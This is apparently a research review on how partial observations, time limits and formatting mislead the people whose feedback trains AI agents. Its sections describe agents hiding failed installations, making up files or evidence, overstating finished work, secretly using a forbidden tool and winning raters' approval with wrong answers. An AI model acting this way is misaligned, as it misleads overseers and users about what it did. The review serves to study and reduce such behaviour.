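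People's comments help explain why they liked the text. One participant had noticed the agent turning at odd moments and wrote, "The summary explains why." But the language model had no access to the agent's neural network or Q-values and had inferred the reasons from behavior, as a viewer would. Another summary described an agent that avoided lava as having "awareness of environmental hazards," though the agent would behave the same way if it had only learned to avoid squares of a certain color.

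Text explanations can also draw on the agent's training. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) train extra models alongside the agent, one for each source of reward, to estimate how strongly that source affects each situation. If a user asks why a robot went down instead of up, the system compares the two routes and might answer that going up risks a fall on the stairs. Participants predicted the agent's actions better with these explanations than with other common types. However, the extra models don't help choose the action, so the answer describes what the agent could gain or lose on each route and may miss why it chose one over the other.

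### Information and plausibility

Explanations helped most clearly when they supplied a fact that viewers needed to answer the question and could not see in the footage. Nobody could tell from ordinary play that the Breakout agent was reading hint pixels, and the fast driver's priorities were harder to guess from the highway videos. Saliency maps added little to good Ms. Pac-Man clips because even an accurate account of where an agent looks rarely shows whether it plays well.

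An explanation is more likely to add only plausibility if it comes from outside the process that chose the action and nobody has tested it. Testing is often possible. If a company's caption says that its robot is waiting because of the van, the city official can ask to see the robot at the same curb without the van, and then with the van but with the painted line covered. If the robot still waits without the van, the caption is wrong, however well it fitted the original clip.

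The main experiments on saliency maps, reward charts, the bottle-opening robot and text summaries all used explanations meant to be accurate, so they don't show whether people would notice a wrong one. Researchers could find out by giving some viewers an explanation made for a different agent. If those viewers' trust rose just as much, the increase could not have come from learning anything about the agent in the video.

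## A theory of raters who see only part of the behavior, 2024

The simulated hand that hovered in front of an object in 2017 got good ratings because the camera showed raters only part of what had happened. Software agents often work out of sight too. A chatbot may read web pages that its user never sees, yet the user still rates it with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches an agent when its raters have only a partial observation, a view that omits some of what happened.

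### Returns as the rater sees them

In the model, the agent sees the full state of its environment at every step, while the rater sees only an observation of each state, such as a line in a log. From these observations the rater forms a belief, which gives a probability to each trajectory that might have produced the log. The log's apparent value is then an average over those trajectories:

G_obs = sum of (probability of each trajectory × its return)

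A trajectory's return, G, is its total reward. Raters choose between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but with G_obs in place of G. The training program treats each choice as if it were based on what the agent actually did, so with enough comparisons it learns G_obs and trains the agent to maximize that.

Suppose an agent has to install a program, and a successful installation leaves the log empty. In this invented example, a success is worth 1, a failure with an error message is worth 0, and a failure whose message the agent hides is worth −0.1. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded and a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, so the rater values the empty log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.1) = 0.78. The rater values an error message at 0. Training therefore favors hiding the error, even though a hidden failure is slightly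 worse than a reported one.

This reverses if the rater gives success only a 5% chance. The rater then values an empty log at −0.045, and an agent that has failed does better to show the error. The reversal happens below about 9%, so only a very suspicious rater would teach this agent to report its failures.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A trajectory's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Neither can be less than zero:

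E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

With the 80% rater, a hidden failure appears to be worth 0.78 but is worth −0.1, so its overestimation error is 0.88. A real success has an underestimation error of 0.22.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference, usually the policy that is truly best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to raters than the reference and has more overestimation error on average. It shows overjustification if it is truly worse than the reference but has less underestimation error on average. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

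The 5% rater can cause overjustification. To this rater, a real success with an empty log looks nearly worthless. If the agent prints a long report that proves the success, the effort of reading it lowers the result's true value from 1 to 0.7, but the rater now also values the result at 0.7. Training therefore favors the report. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who could explain last week's work to an adviser in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser ends up better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

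### Why one of the two must occur

Let J be a policy's average true return and J_obs the average return it appears to have. The main theorem is that a policy with the highest J_obs but not the highest J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to a policy with the highest J but not the highest J_obs. The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, that raters choose according to the formula, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest J_obs.

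The proof starts from the fact that for any trajectory, overestimation minus underestimation equals how good it looks minus how good it is. The same holds for a policy's averages:

average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs − J

Going from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right side of the equation goes up. The left side must go up too, so either overestimation rises or underestimation falls. A rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation because the policy also looks better, and a fall in underestimation is overjustification because the policy is also worse.

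This result follows mostly from the definitions, so it holds for any belief the rater might have, even an unreasonable one. For the same reason, we can't use it to work out how often training goes wrong or how bad the results are. A misleading policy also isn't always a bad one. Lang and colleagues give a small example in which training picks the best action, which looks even better than it is, and another in which training picks a poor action that looks worse than it is.

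The theorem also applies to direct preference optimization, a common alternative to RLHF that trains an agent on people's choices without a separate reward model.

### Hiding a failed installation

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt at CUDA costs 5, or 6 if the agent suppresses the error message. (The extra penalty for hiding can vary in the paper, and is 1 here.)

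Suppressing errors doesn't suppress the message that confirms a success. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent must have either stopped there or hidden a failure. The rater's suspicion is the probability that it hid a failure. These are the average returns if CUDA installs successfully half the time:

| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return, suspicion 50% | Apparent return, suspicion 90% |
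|---|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

An open failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. At 50% suspicion, a log that mentions only the drivers appears to be worth −2, so hiding the error is better for the agent. At 90%, the same log appears to be worth −4.4, so logging the error is better. The two options are equal when suspicion is five sixths, or about 83%.

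Making raters more suspicious can also lead training to the wrong behavior. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, because trying CUDA openly returns −2.5 on average. But a rater with 90% suspicion values stopping at −4.4, because it leaves the same log as a hidden failure. Training therefore selects the open attempt, which wastes effort but shows the rater what happened.

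Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads training to the right policy. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while trying CUDA with errors hidden leaves that log only when the attempt fails and otherwise leaves a visible success. Trying with errors hidden therefore always looks better than stopping.

### Long output that proves a success

The second example has the opposite kind of log, which by default reports errors but not successes. The agent installs the programming language Python, worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, a Python library worth another 5. A failed attempt costs 1. The agent can also turn on detailed output, which proves that NumPy installed but costs the rater 1 to read. If the log mentions only Python, the agent either skipped NumPy or installed it quietly. The rater's trust is the probability of a quiet success.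 With an even chance of success, the returns are:

| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return, trust 10% | Apparent return, trust 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Installs NumPy quietly | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Installs NumPy with detailed output | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the rater's trust is below 30%, the agent learns to print output that the rater doesn't want. If trust is higher, the agent learns to skip the work, because the rater will assume that it was done.

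The quiet installation is best, but it doesn't look best at any level of trust, because skipping NumPy leaves the same log as a quiet success with no risk of an error message. Changing the rater's belief can't solve this, but changing the log could. If the log included one short line confirming a success, raters could tell a quiet installation from no installation. The white lines that helped raters judge depth in the grasping task were a similar fix.

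### What choices reveal when the belief is known

Part of the trouble is that the training program takes raters to have seen everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a program could learn if it knew exactly what raters believe after each possible log. It could work out the true returns, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, except for what they call the ambiguity. This is the set of changes to the returns that would leave all of the rater's choices the same. (In the paper's notation it is ker B ∩ im Γ: changes that average to zero under every belief the rater forms, and that some assignment of rewards to states could produce.)

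The NumPy example has no ambiguity. At 90% trust, the log that mentions only Python appears to be worth 5.5, a weighted average of the values of a quiet success and of skipping. We can work out the value of skipping from other logs. Doing nothing is worth 1 more than an immediate failure, and installing Python and then failing is worth 0, so installing Python and then stopping must be worth 1. If a quiet success is worth x, then 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so x = 6, which is the correct value.

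The CUDA example remains ambiguous. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the rater's choices depend only on an average of the returns in the two cases. If the rater considers the cases equally likely, the true returns of 11 and 11 fit the choices, but so do returns of 1 for a success with errors logged and 21 for a success with errors suppressed, since both pairs average 11. A program that inferred the second pair would teach the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the rater's belief.

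Where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns, though the size of the error depends on the case. In the NumPy example, suppose the program's estimate of trust is 5 percentage points too low. The program infers that a quiet success is worth 6.3 instead of 6 if the real figure is 90%, but 11 if it is 10%, because the rater's choices then carry so little information about quiet successes.

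Lang and colleagues ran both examples with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four settings, while a version given the rater's belief found the best policy in three. That version failed in the CUDA setting with an even chance of success, where ambiguity remained. The same ambiguity was present in the other CUDA setting, so the researchers attributed its success there to luck. When they varied the rater's belief and the penalties, ordinary RLHF switched behavior exactly where the theory predicted for CUDA, and matched the theory in all but four combinations for NumPy. The simulated rater followed the model's formula, so these experiments check the calculations but not whether people judge logs this way.

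### Beliefs that nobody can write down

Real logs can run to thousands of lines, and nobody assigns a probability to every trajectory consistent with one. Beliefs also differ from person to person. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré propose describing a rater's beliefs more simply, as a list of features and how strongly the rater believes each is present. If a rater praises the hovering hand because it seems to have grasped the ball, the program can attribute the praise to grasping and reward grasping instead of hovering.

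This works fully only if the rater's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. If a rater assumes that every fast delivery robot is also careless, the ratings can't show which of the two the rater dislikes. Lang and Forré also prove that the program doesn't need the rater's exact features. It can use a larger set if weighted sums of the features in that set reproduce the rater's features, and if the rater's beliefs still vary enough to separate the features in the larger set. They suggest looking for such a set inside large AI models, but their paper is purely theoretical.

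The learning program may also have incomplete information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a program that has to infer hidden parts of the situation before it can learn from people's choices. Collecting more comparisons from people reduces part of the program's error, but not the part that depends on how accurately it models the environment.

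The formula for raters' choices is idealized too, but a more realistic one would not remove the basic problem. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses among actions A, B and C. Raters recognize the result of A but can't tell the results of B and C apart. C is the best action, although it occasionally has the same result as A. If raters prefer the result that B and C share, the agent learns to choose B, which produces it every time. If they prefer A's result, the agent learns to choose A, so it doesn't learn to choose C in either case.

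### Raters who learn the agent's habits

The rater in the model never learns what the agent tends to do. In the CUDA example with 50% suspicion, training teaches the agent to hide errors, and after that every log that mentions only the drivers conceals a failure. A rater who noticed this would raise the suspicion to 100% and rate hiding at its true value of 3.0, below open logging at 3.5.

Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the rater knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly about the environment, J_obs equals J and the problem disappears. They call this case unrealistic, since someone who knew the policy that well would hardly need to watch the agent. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that a person who knows an assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs when the assistant interferes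 with what they see, because the interference makes them less certain but not systematically wrong.

Real raters probably fall somewhere in between. Someone who reads hundreds of logs may learn what it usually means when a log shows no error, but only by finding out afterward what happened. Lang and colleagues mention, as one option, combining cheap ratings of partial records with some expensive ratings of full ones. If the raters themselves see some of the full records, they can also correct their beliefs. They would have to keep doing this, because once the agent logs its errors openly, raters see nothing in the logs to keep them suspicious. If their suspicion falls back below 83%, the agent again benefits from hiding errors.

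### Agents that choose what people see

Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions. They acknowledge that this leaves out agents that report on their own work, such as one that manages your savings and assures you that they are growing. One could treat the agent's message as part of the state, but the rater would then need a belief about what every possible wording implies.

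Agents already write misleading reports. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models as agents in environments that prevented them from doing the task as asked. The agents typically concealed the failure, for example by guessing a result or making up a file. In a case from *DecepEval* (2026), an agent under pressure from an evaluation correctly identified a software defect and left the file unchanged, but its report overstated how much it had finished. Neither result shows that training on partial observations caused the behavior.

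Emmons and colleagues drop the assumption and let an assistant's actions affect what a person sees. Even an assistant that shares the person's goals perfectly may sometimes withhold information. It may have no other way to signal something that only it knows. It may also need to see what the person chooses without the information in order to learn what they want, though this reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they prefer. Finally, it may withhold details from someone who makes more mistakes when shown everything. An agent can therefore hide something without working against the person, although none of these reasons fits *DecepEval*'s overstated report well. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that giving a person more information can give an AI system reason to defer to them less often about switching it off.

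Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the agent about what they couldn't see. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this approach: developers who train an agent only by giving feedback on its behavior can't be certain it will be honest, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that reports what it believes and an agent that predicts which answers the evaluator will accept give the same answers as long as the evaluator is right. Their answers differ later, when the evaluator is wrong. The proof rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce a dishonest agent.

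### Tests with language models

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested a similar problem with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see a table of product facts that was hidden from its customers. A purchase scored up to 1, depending on the price, if it met the customer's requirement, and −1 if it didn't. Buying nothing scored 0. When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot said that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

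The researchers then showed raters a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. The true score rose during training and ended above zero. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. Another language model played the customers and raters during training, which makes this weaker evidence about people. But in a separate online study, human participants made better choices with the chatbot trained this way and were more satisfied. Lang and Forré cite other experiments in which trained language models misled people who had little time or expertise to check their answers.

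In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues trained three small language models to answer questions by searching for information. The models also had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. The training reward depended only on the outcome, not on how a model reached it.

| Model | Used the forbidden tool before training | Used it after training | Used it after training and passed the result off as ordinary search |
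|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2% | 99.7% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% | 99.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 100.0% | 5.2% |

This is strong evidence that training can reinforce a forbidden action that the evaluation doesn't check. It is weaker evidence about raters' beliefs, because the reward depended on success at the task, not on a person guessing at behavior that a log didn't show. Most of the models' answers also didn't disguise where the information came from, so the models broke the rule far more often than they hid it.

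In a role-playing task, where an agent had to decide whether to admit a mistake or a hidden motive, Qwen3-8B's rate of deception fell from 69% to 31% with training. This contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that training drove deception to nearly 100% in all of their tasks. To reduce deception, the researchers trained a second model to find evidence of it in the full record and penalized the agent for it, which cut use of the forbidden tool to about zero.

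## Written answers that persuade raters without being correct, 2024 to 2026

Raters can misjudge an answer even when they have all the material they need to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people that material but only a few minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right. After RLHF, the models were hardly better at their tasks, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. This resembles deceptive inflation, except that the raters lacked time rather than access to information.

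### Training on approval

In the first task, a model read a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's tests (34 on average).

The researchers trained two small models using three training signals. For the passages, one reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments on this task. Another was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with passing the two easiest official tests (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49).

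The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training.

| Training signal | Raters' accuracy, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
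|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of this task | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The increases in false positives given in the paper's abstract, 24.1% and 18.3%, are percentage points (from 41.0% to 65.1%, and from 29.6% to 47.9%). In relative terms, raters accepted wrong answers about 60% more often. After the first kind of training, raters judging the passages did worse than guessing, which would have been right half the time.

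The raters put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes per question both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

Before training, the passage model also made up evidence, but often the evidence was irrelevant or the argument switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it chose better fragments of the passage and made up more convincing evidence. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree.

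The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters struggled to follow the code and relied on their own tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's more readable attempt passed 58.3%. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

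When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. The misleading answers therefore seem to result from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### A dispute about the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model trained to answer questions about passages had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The training program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to a check by GPT-4o. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original training, the model gave the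 same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with Llama 3.1, a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. But they didn't repeat the study with human raters, who might still have accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than before training.

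The program results are harder to dismiss. Even the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they would be somewhat surprised if the setup's flaws explained most of the effect on programs. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code.

In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check long articles. That is a fair model of a rater who never opens the source, but the paper didn't mention the choice and presented its setup as standard practice. The passage experiments show what can happen when the training signal can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they are weak evidence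 of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet," and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products, but their doubts concern feedback from hired raters.

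Chat models can win more votes without improving much on tests of skill. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chat model, then received the votes on their own model and three more days of training. After adjustment for style, eight of the ten models became more popular relative to a fixed reference model. The median improvement on skill benchmarks was only 2% of the gap between the untrained model and the reference, and models that gained more votes didn't tend to gain more skill. Benchmarks with fixed answer formats miss much of what makes a reply useful, so these results don't show that the new answers were misleading. The model that gained the most popularity had been giving very short answers, and its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508.

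### Length, formatting and tone

The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in *RSI Arena*'s first round. It won 57% when the answers were of similar length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Training can pick up this preference. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found that reward models' scores correlate strongly with length and that training on those scores consistently makes answers longer.

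In the largest recent analysis of formatting, *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. When they considered bold text alone, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning. That fell to 19% when they accounted for headers, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when they also accounted for length and language. For two otherwise equal answers, 11% higher odds means winning 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. Varied vocabulary, which people can notice only by reading, had a slightly stronger link with winning (17% higher odds).

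Tone also affects which answers raters prefer. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Confidence is distinct from enthusiasm, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved of flawed answers that sounded assertive.

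### How comparison sites adjust for style

Comparison sites rank models with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each model a strength in place of a reward. Since 2024, some have added a term for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which in its simplest form is:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[strength of A − strength of B + γd]))

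Here d is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and γ measures how strongly votes depend on d. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 tokens against 40 a large difference (d = −0.33) and 500 against 520 a tiny one (d = −0.02). The full version has similar terms for headers, lists and bold text.

Suppose A's answers are always twice as long as B's, so d is 1/3, and A wins 60% of the votes. If γ is 1.2, the length term is 0.4, which alone produces a 60% win rate, so the adjusted ranking ranks the two models equally. The site can't estimate γ from the votes between A and B, because A's answers are always twice as long. It has to use pairs of models whose relative lengths vary, and check whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer than usual relative to its rival's.

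These estimates vary a lot between sets of votes. *RSI Arena* reports the following coefficients, each for a difference of one standard deviation:

| Style feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | *RSI Arena*, first round | *RSI Arena*, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

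A coefficient of 0.394 means the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins about 60% of the time. *RSI Arena* had only about 800 to 1,100 usable votes per round, so its estimates are imprecise. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so it is hard to know which feature voters responded to.

On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues didn't find that adjustment makes rankings a better measure of ability, though many people would find the new order more believable. Among 38 models with scores on a broad index of capabilities, the correlation with that index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjustment for formatting, and 0.64 after adjustment for formatting, length and language. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be chance. The index didn't cover GPT-5.3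 or Mistral Medium, so it can't be used to check their new places.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has shown adjusted rankings by default since May 2025. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it also started correcting votes from one type of comparison to offset an advantage for the answer on the left and for models from the same company as the one the user had just been talking to. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a site that also adjusts for loading time.

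### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations can attract votes even when they are irrelevant. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. In about 800 conversations, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Users rewarded supporting citations (coefficient 0.29) and irrelevant ones (0.27) about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

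This is a correlation, and answers with more irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. But an irrelevant citation doesn't help anyone check the claim, so its appeal is hard to explain as a preference for useful presentation. A plausible explanation is that many users took the citations as a sign of reliability without opening them.

Experts who can check the sources seem harder to persuade with citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 choices that researchers made between answers to scientific questions. With length and content held equal, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than the other was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen. Spreading citations over more sources made an answer 1.8 points more likely to be chosen. In a second set of 169 choices, people with or studying for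 PhDs penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. These raters differed from Search Arena's users in expertise, questions and access to the sources, so the comparison can't show which difference made them stricter.

### Explanations, source passages and opposing arguments

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to check factual claims. Some read a language model's explanation of why the claim was true or false, and others read passages from a search engine. Those who read explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations when the explanations were wrong.

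Showing the explanation and the passages together was no better than showing the passages alone. A fluent explanation may discourage readers from checking it against the passages. Si and colleagues also gave people one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. This reduced overreliance but wasn't significantly better than showing the passages alone.

Wen and colleagues' later experiment suggests that access to a source doesn't help much without time to read it. Their raters could see the whole passage beside the model's argument, but they had only three minutes, and reading 5,000 tokens at a normal speed takes about 15. They could look up a quotation but didn't have time to check whether the rest of the passage contradicted it. People who review software agents' long logs have a similar problem.

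Opposing arguments could help raters, because each side has a reason to point out what the other left out. Wen and colleagues list debate between models among the methods that might help, but note that researchers have seldom tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors. Debate also helps only if at least one side finds the error and can explain it in the time the rater has.

### When formatting helps the reader

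Some format preferences are reasonable, since headings help people find what they need and a longer answer may be more complete. In these cases, adjusting for style would remove part of what makes an answer good. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers because it is solving the problem more carefully. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this extra length from padding.

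There is some evidence that raters want formatting and length that suit the task. On Compar:IA, code blocks were associated with winning in programming tasks and losing in writing tasks. In Search Arena, length mattered less than half as much for simple factual questions as it did overall. Neither pattern rules out that presentation also misleads raters, because a heading can make an answer easier to read and also make a wrong answer look more careful than it is.

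Votes alone can't separate these effects. Zilinskas and colleagues call for experiments that change the presentation and keep the content fixed. If the researchers also know which answers are correct, they can check whether a format helps people decide. In this invented example, half of the answers are correct:

| Version | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Right decisions |
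|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 70% | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| Clear headings | 80% | 30% | 55% | 75% |
| Irrelevant citations | 80% | 50% | 65% | 65% |

Headings help people tell right answers from wrong ones but don't raise overall approval. Irrelevant citations raise approval without improving decisions, and an agent trained on approval would learn to add them. A study should also record reading time, since a format that halves it without changing accuracy is still useful.

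Many questions, such as how to plan a career change, have no single correct answer. For these, researchers could instead compare the choices of people who have a few minutes with those of people who have the sources and plenty of time. If the advantage of bold text disappears in the second group, it probably came from haste. The two groups need to be different people because those who have already voted may stick with their first choice to be consistent.

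## Viewing interfaces that change the preferences people state, 2025

Zilinskas and colleagues called for experiments that vary how an answer looks while its content stays fixed. In robotics, *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (De Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025) had already reported one. The researchers showed people the same pairs of robot paths in virtual reality (VR) and in two kinds of video. They then trained a separate robot policy on the choices from each interface, a step that none of the earlier comparisons of live and filmed robots had included.

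### The same paths in three views

A simulated wheeled robot drove past boxes and a standing person to reach a goal. The two paths in each pair had the same start, goal and obstacles. In VR, participants stood where the person stood. The first-person video showed the view from that spot on an ordinary screen, and the top-down video showed the whole route, with a wooden mannequin marking the person's position.

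Each of 31 people judged 25 pairs in all three interfaces, which makes 2,325 choices. The order of the interfaces was random. Participants watched the two paths in turn and had to pick one, with no ties or replays.

People made the same choice in VR and top-down video 69.2% of the time, in VR and first-person video 68.6%, and in the two kinds of video 67.0%. Random choices would match 50% of the time. When someone's choices differed, the path they picked on video tended to be shorter and more direct than the one they picked in VR, and sometimes passed closer to the person.

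Participants rated their confidence in their evaluations from 1 to 7, and the ratings were significantly higher for VR than for either kind of video. About 81% ranked VR as the most useful interface, and 91% ranked it as the one they would most like to use. Participants also found it more fun. But nobody compared their choices with the ones people would make next to a real robot, so these results don't show that people's answers were better in VR.

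### How much of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency

De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the interface. However, nobody saw the same pair twice in the same interface, so the study can't show how often people would have changed their answers even if the interface had stayed the same.

Suppose that everyone has one fixed preference for each pair, and picks the other path by mistake 18% of the time in VR, 20% with top-down video and 21% with first-person video. Two choices match if both are right or both are mistakes, so VR and top-down video would agree this often:

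0.82 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.20 = 69.2%

The other two figures would be 68.6% and 67.4%, almost exactly what the researchers observed. The agreement figures alone are therefore no evidence that the interfaces had an effect. They don't rule one out either, because three error rates can be made to fit many sets of three agreement figures. VR and first-person video share a viewpoint, so if viewpoint had changed many choices, one would expect those two to agree more often than the other pairs did.

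People can be this inconsistent within a single interface. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, they preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be from about 57% to 78%. Participants could also call two answers about the same, which lowers agreement, and three days is a long gap. People choosing between robot paths within an hour might well be more consistent.

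Feedback on moving agents can be erratic too. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) looked for nearly identical stretches of behavior that the same person had rated at different times in one session, and found examples with very different ratings. The paper presents these as illustrations, not as a measure of how often this happens, so they don't supply the missing baseline either.

*EnQuery* (2024), the method that generated the path pairs, keeps the surroundings constant within a pair because unreliable answers make preference data less useful. Showing each participant five of the 25 pairs twice in the same interface would have measured how reliable the answers were. The interface would account for most of the disagreement if people had repeated 90% of their choices, but for almost none if they had repeated 69%.

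The direction of the changes is better evidence of a real shift than the amount of agreement. At the error rates above, mistakes alone could make the VR choice the roomier path in at most about 55% of disagreements. The study contains about 240 disagreements between VR and each kind of video, so a split of 65% to 35% would be strong evidence. De Heuvel and colleagues report average differences without significance tests because they had not controlled how the two paths in a pair differed. A test of the split wouldn't require that control, since both interfaces showed the same pairs. They planned to release the data, which would let others run the test.

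A later experiment from the same laboratory at the University of Bonn did include statistical tests. In *Point of View*, Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) had 24 people with VR headsets watch identical robot paths from three viewpoints: from above, through the eyes of a pedestrian the robot passed at 0.95 meters, and through the eyes of a pedestrian it passed at 2.53 meters. Participants rated how scary, creepy, uncanny and weird the robot was, from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 2.7 from close up, significantly higher than the 2.3 from above and the 2.2 from farther away.

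The difference is a modest half a point, and it comes from ratings rather than choices between two paths. Still, it is consistent with the earlier study, in which people watching on a screen tended to accept a robot that passed closer. Designers who watch only from above may also miss the benefit of some features. When the robot nodded at the pedestrian, its rating for sociability rose from 3.50 to 4.48 in the close view but stayed at 3.99 from above.

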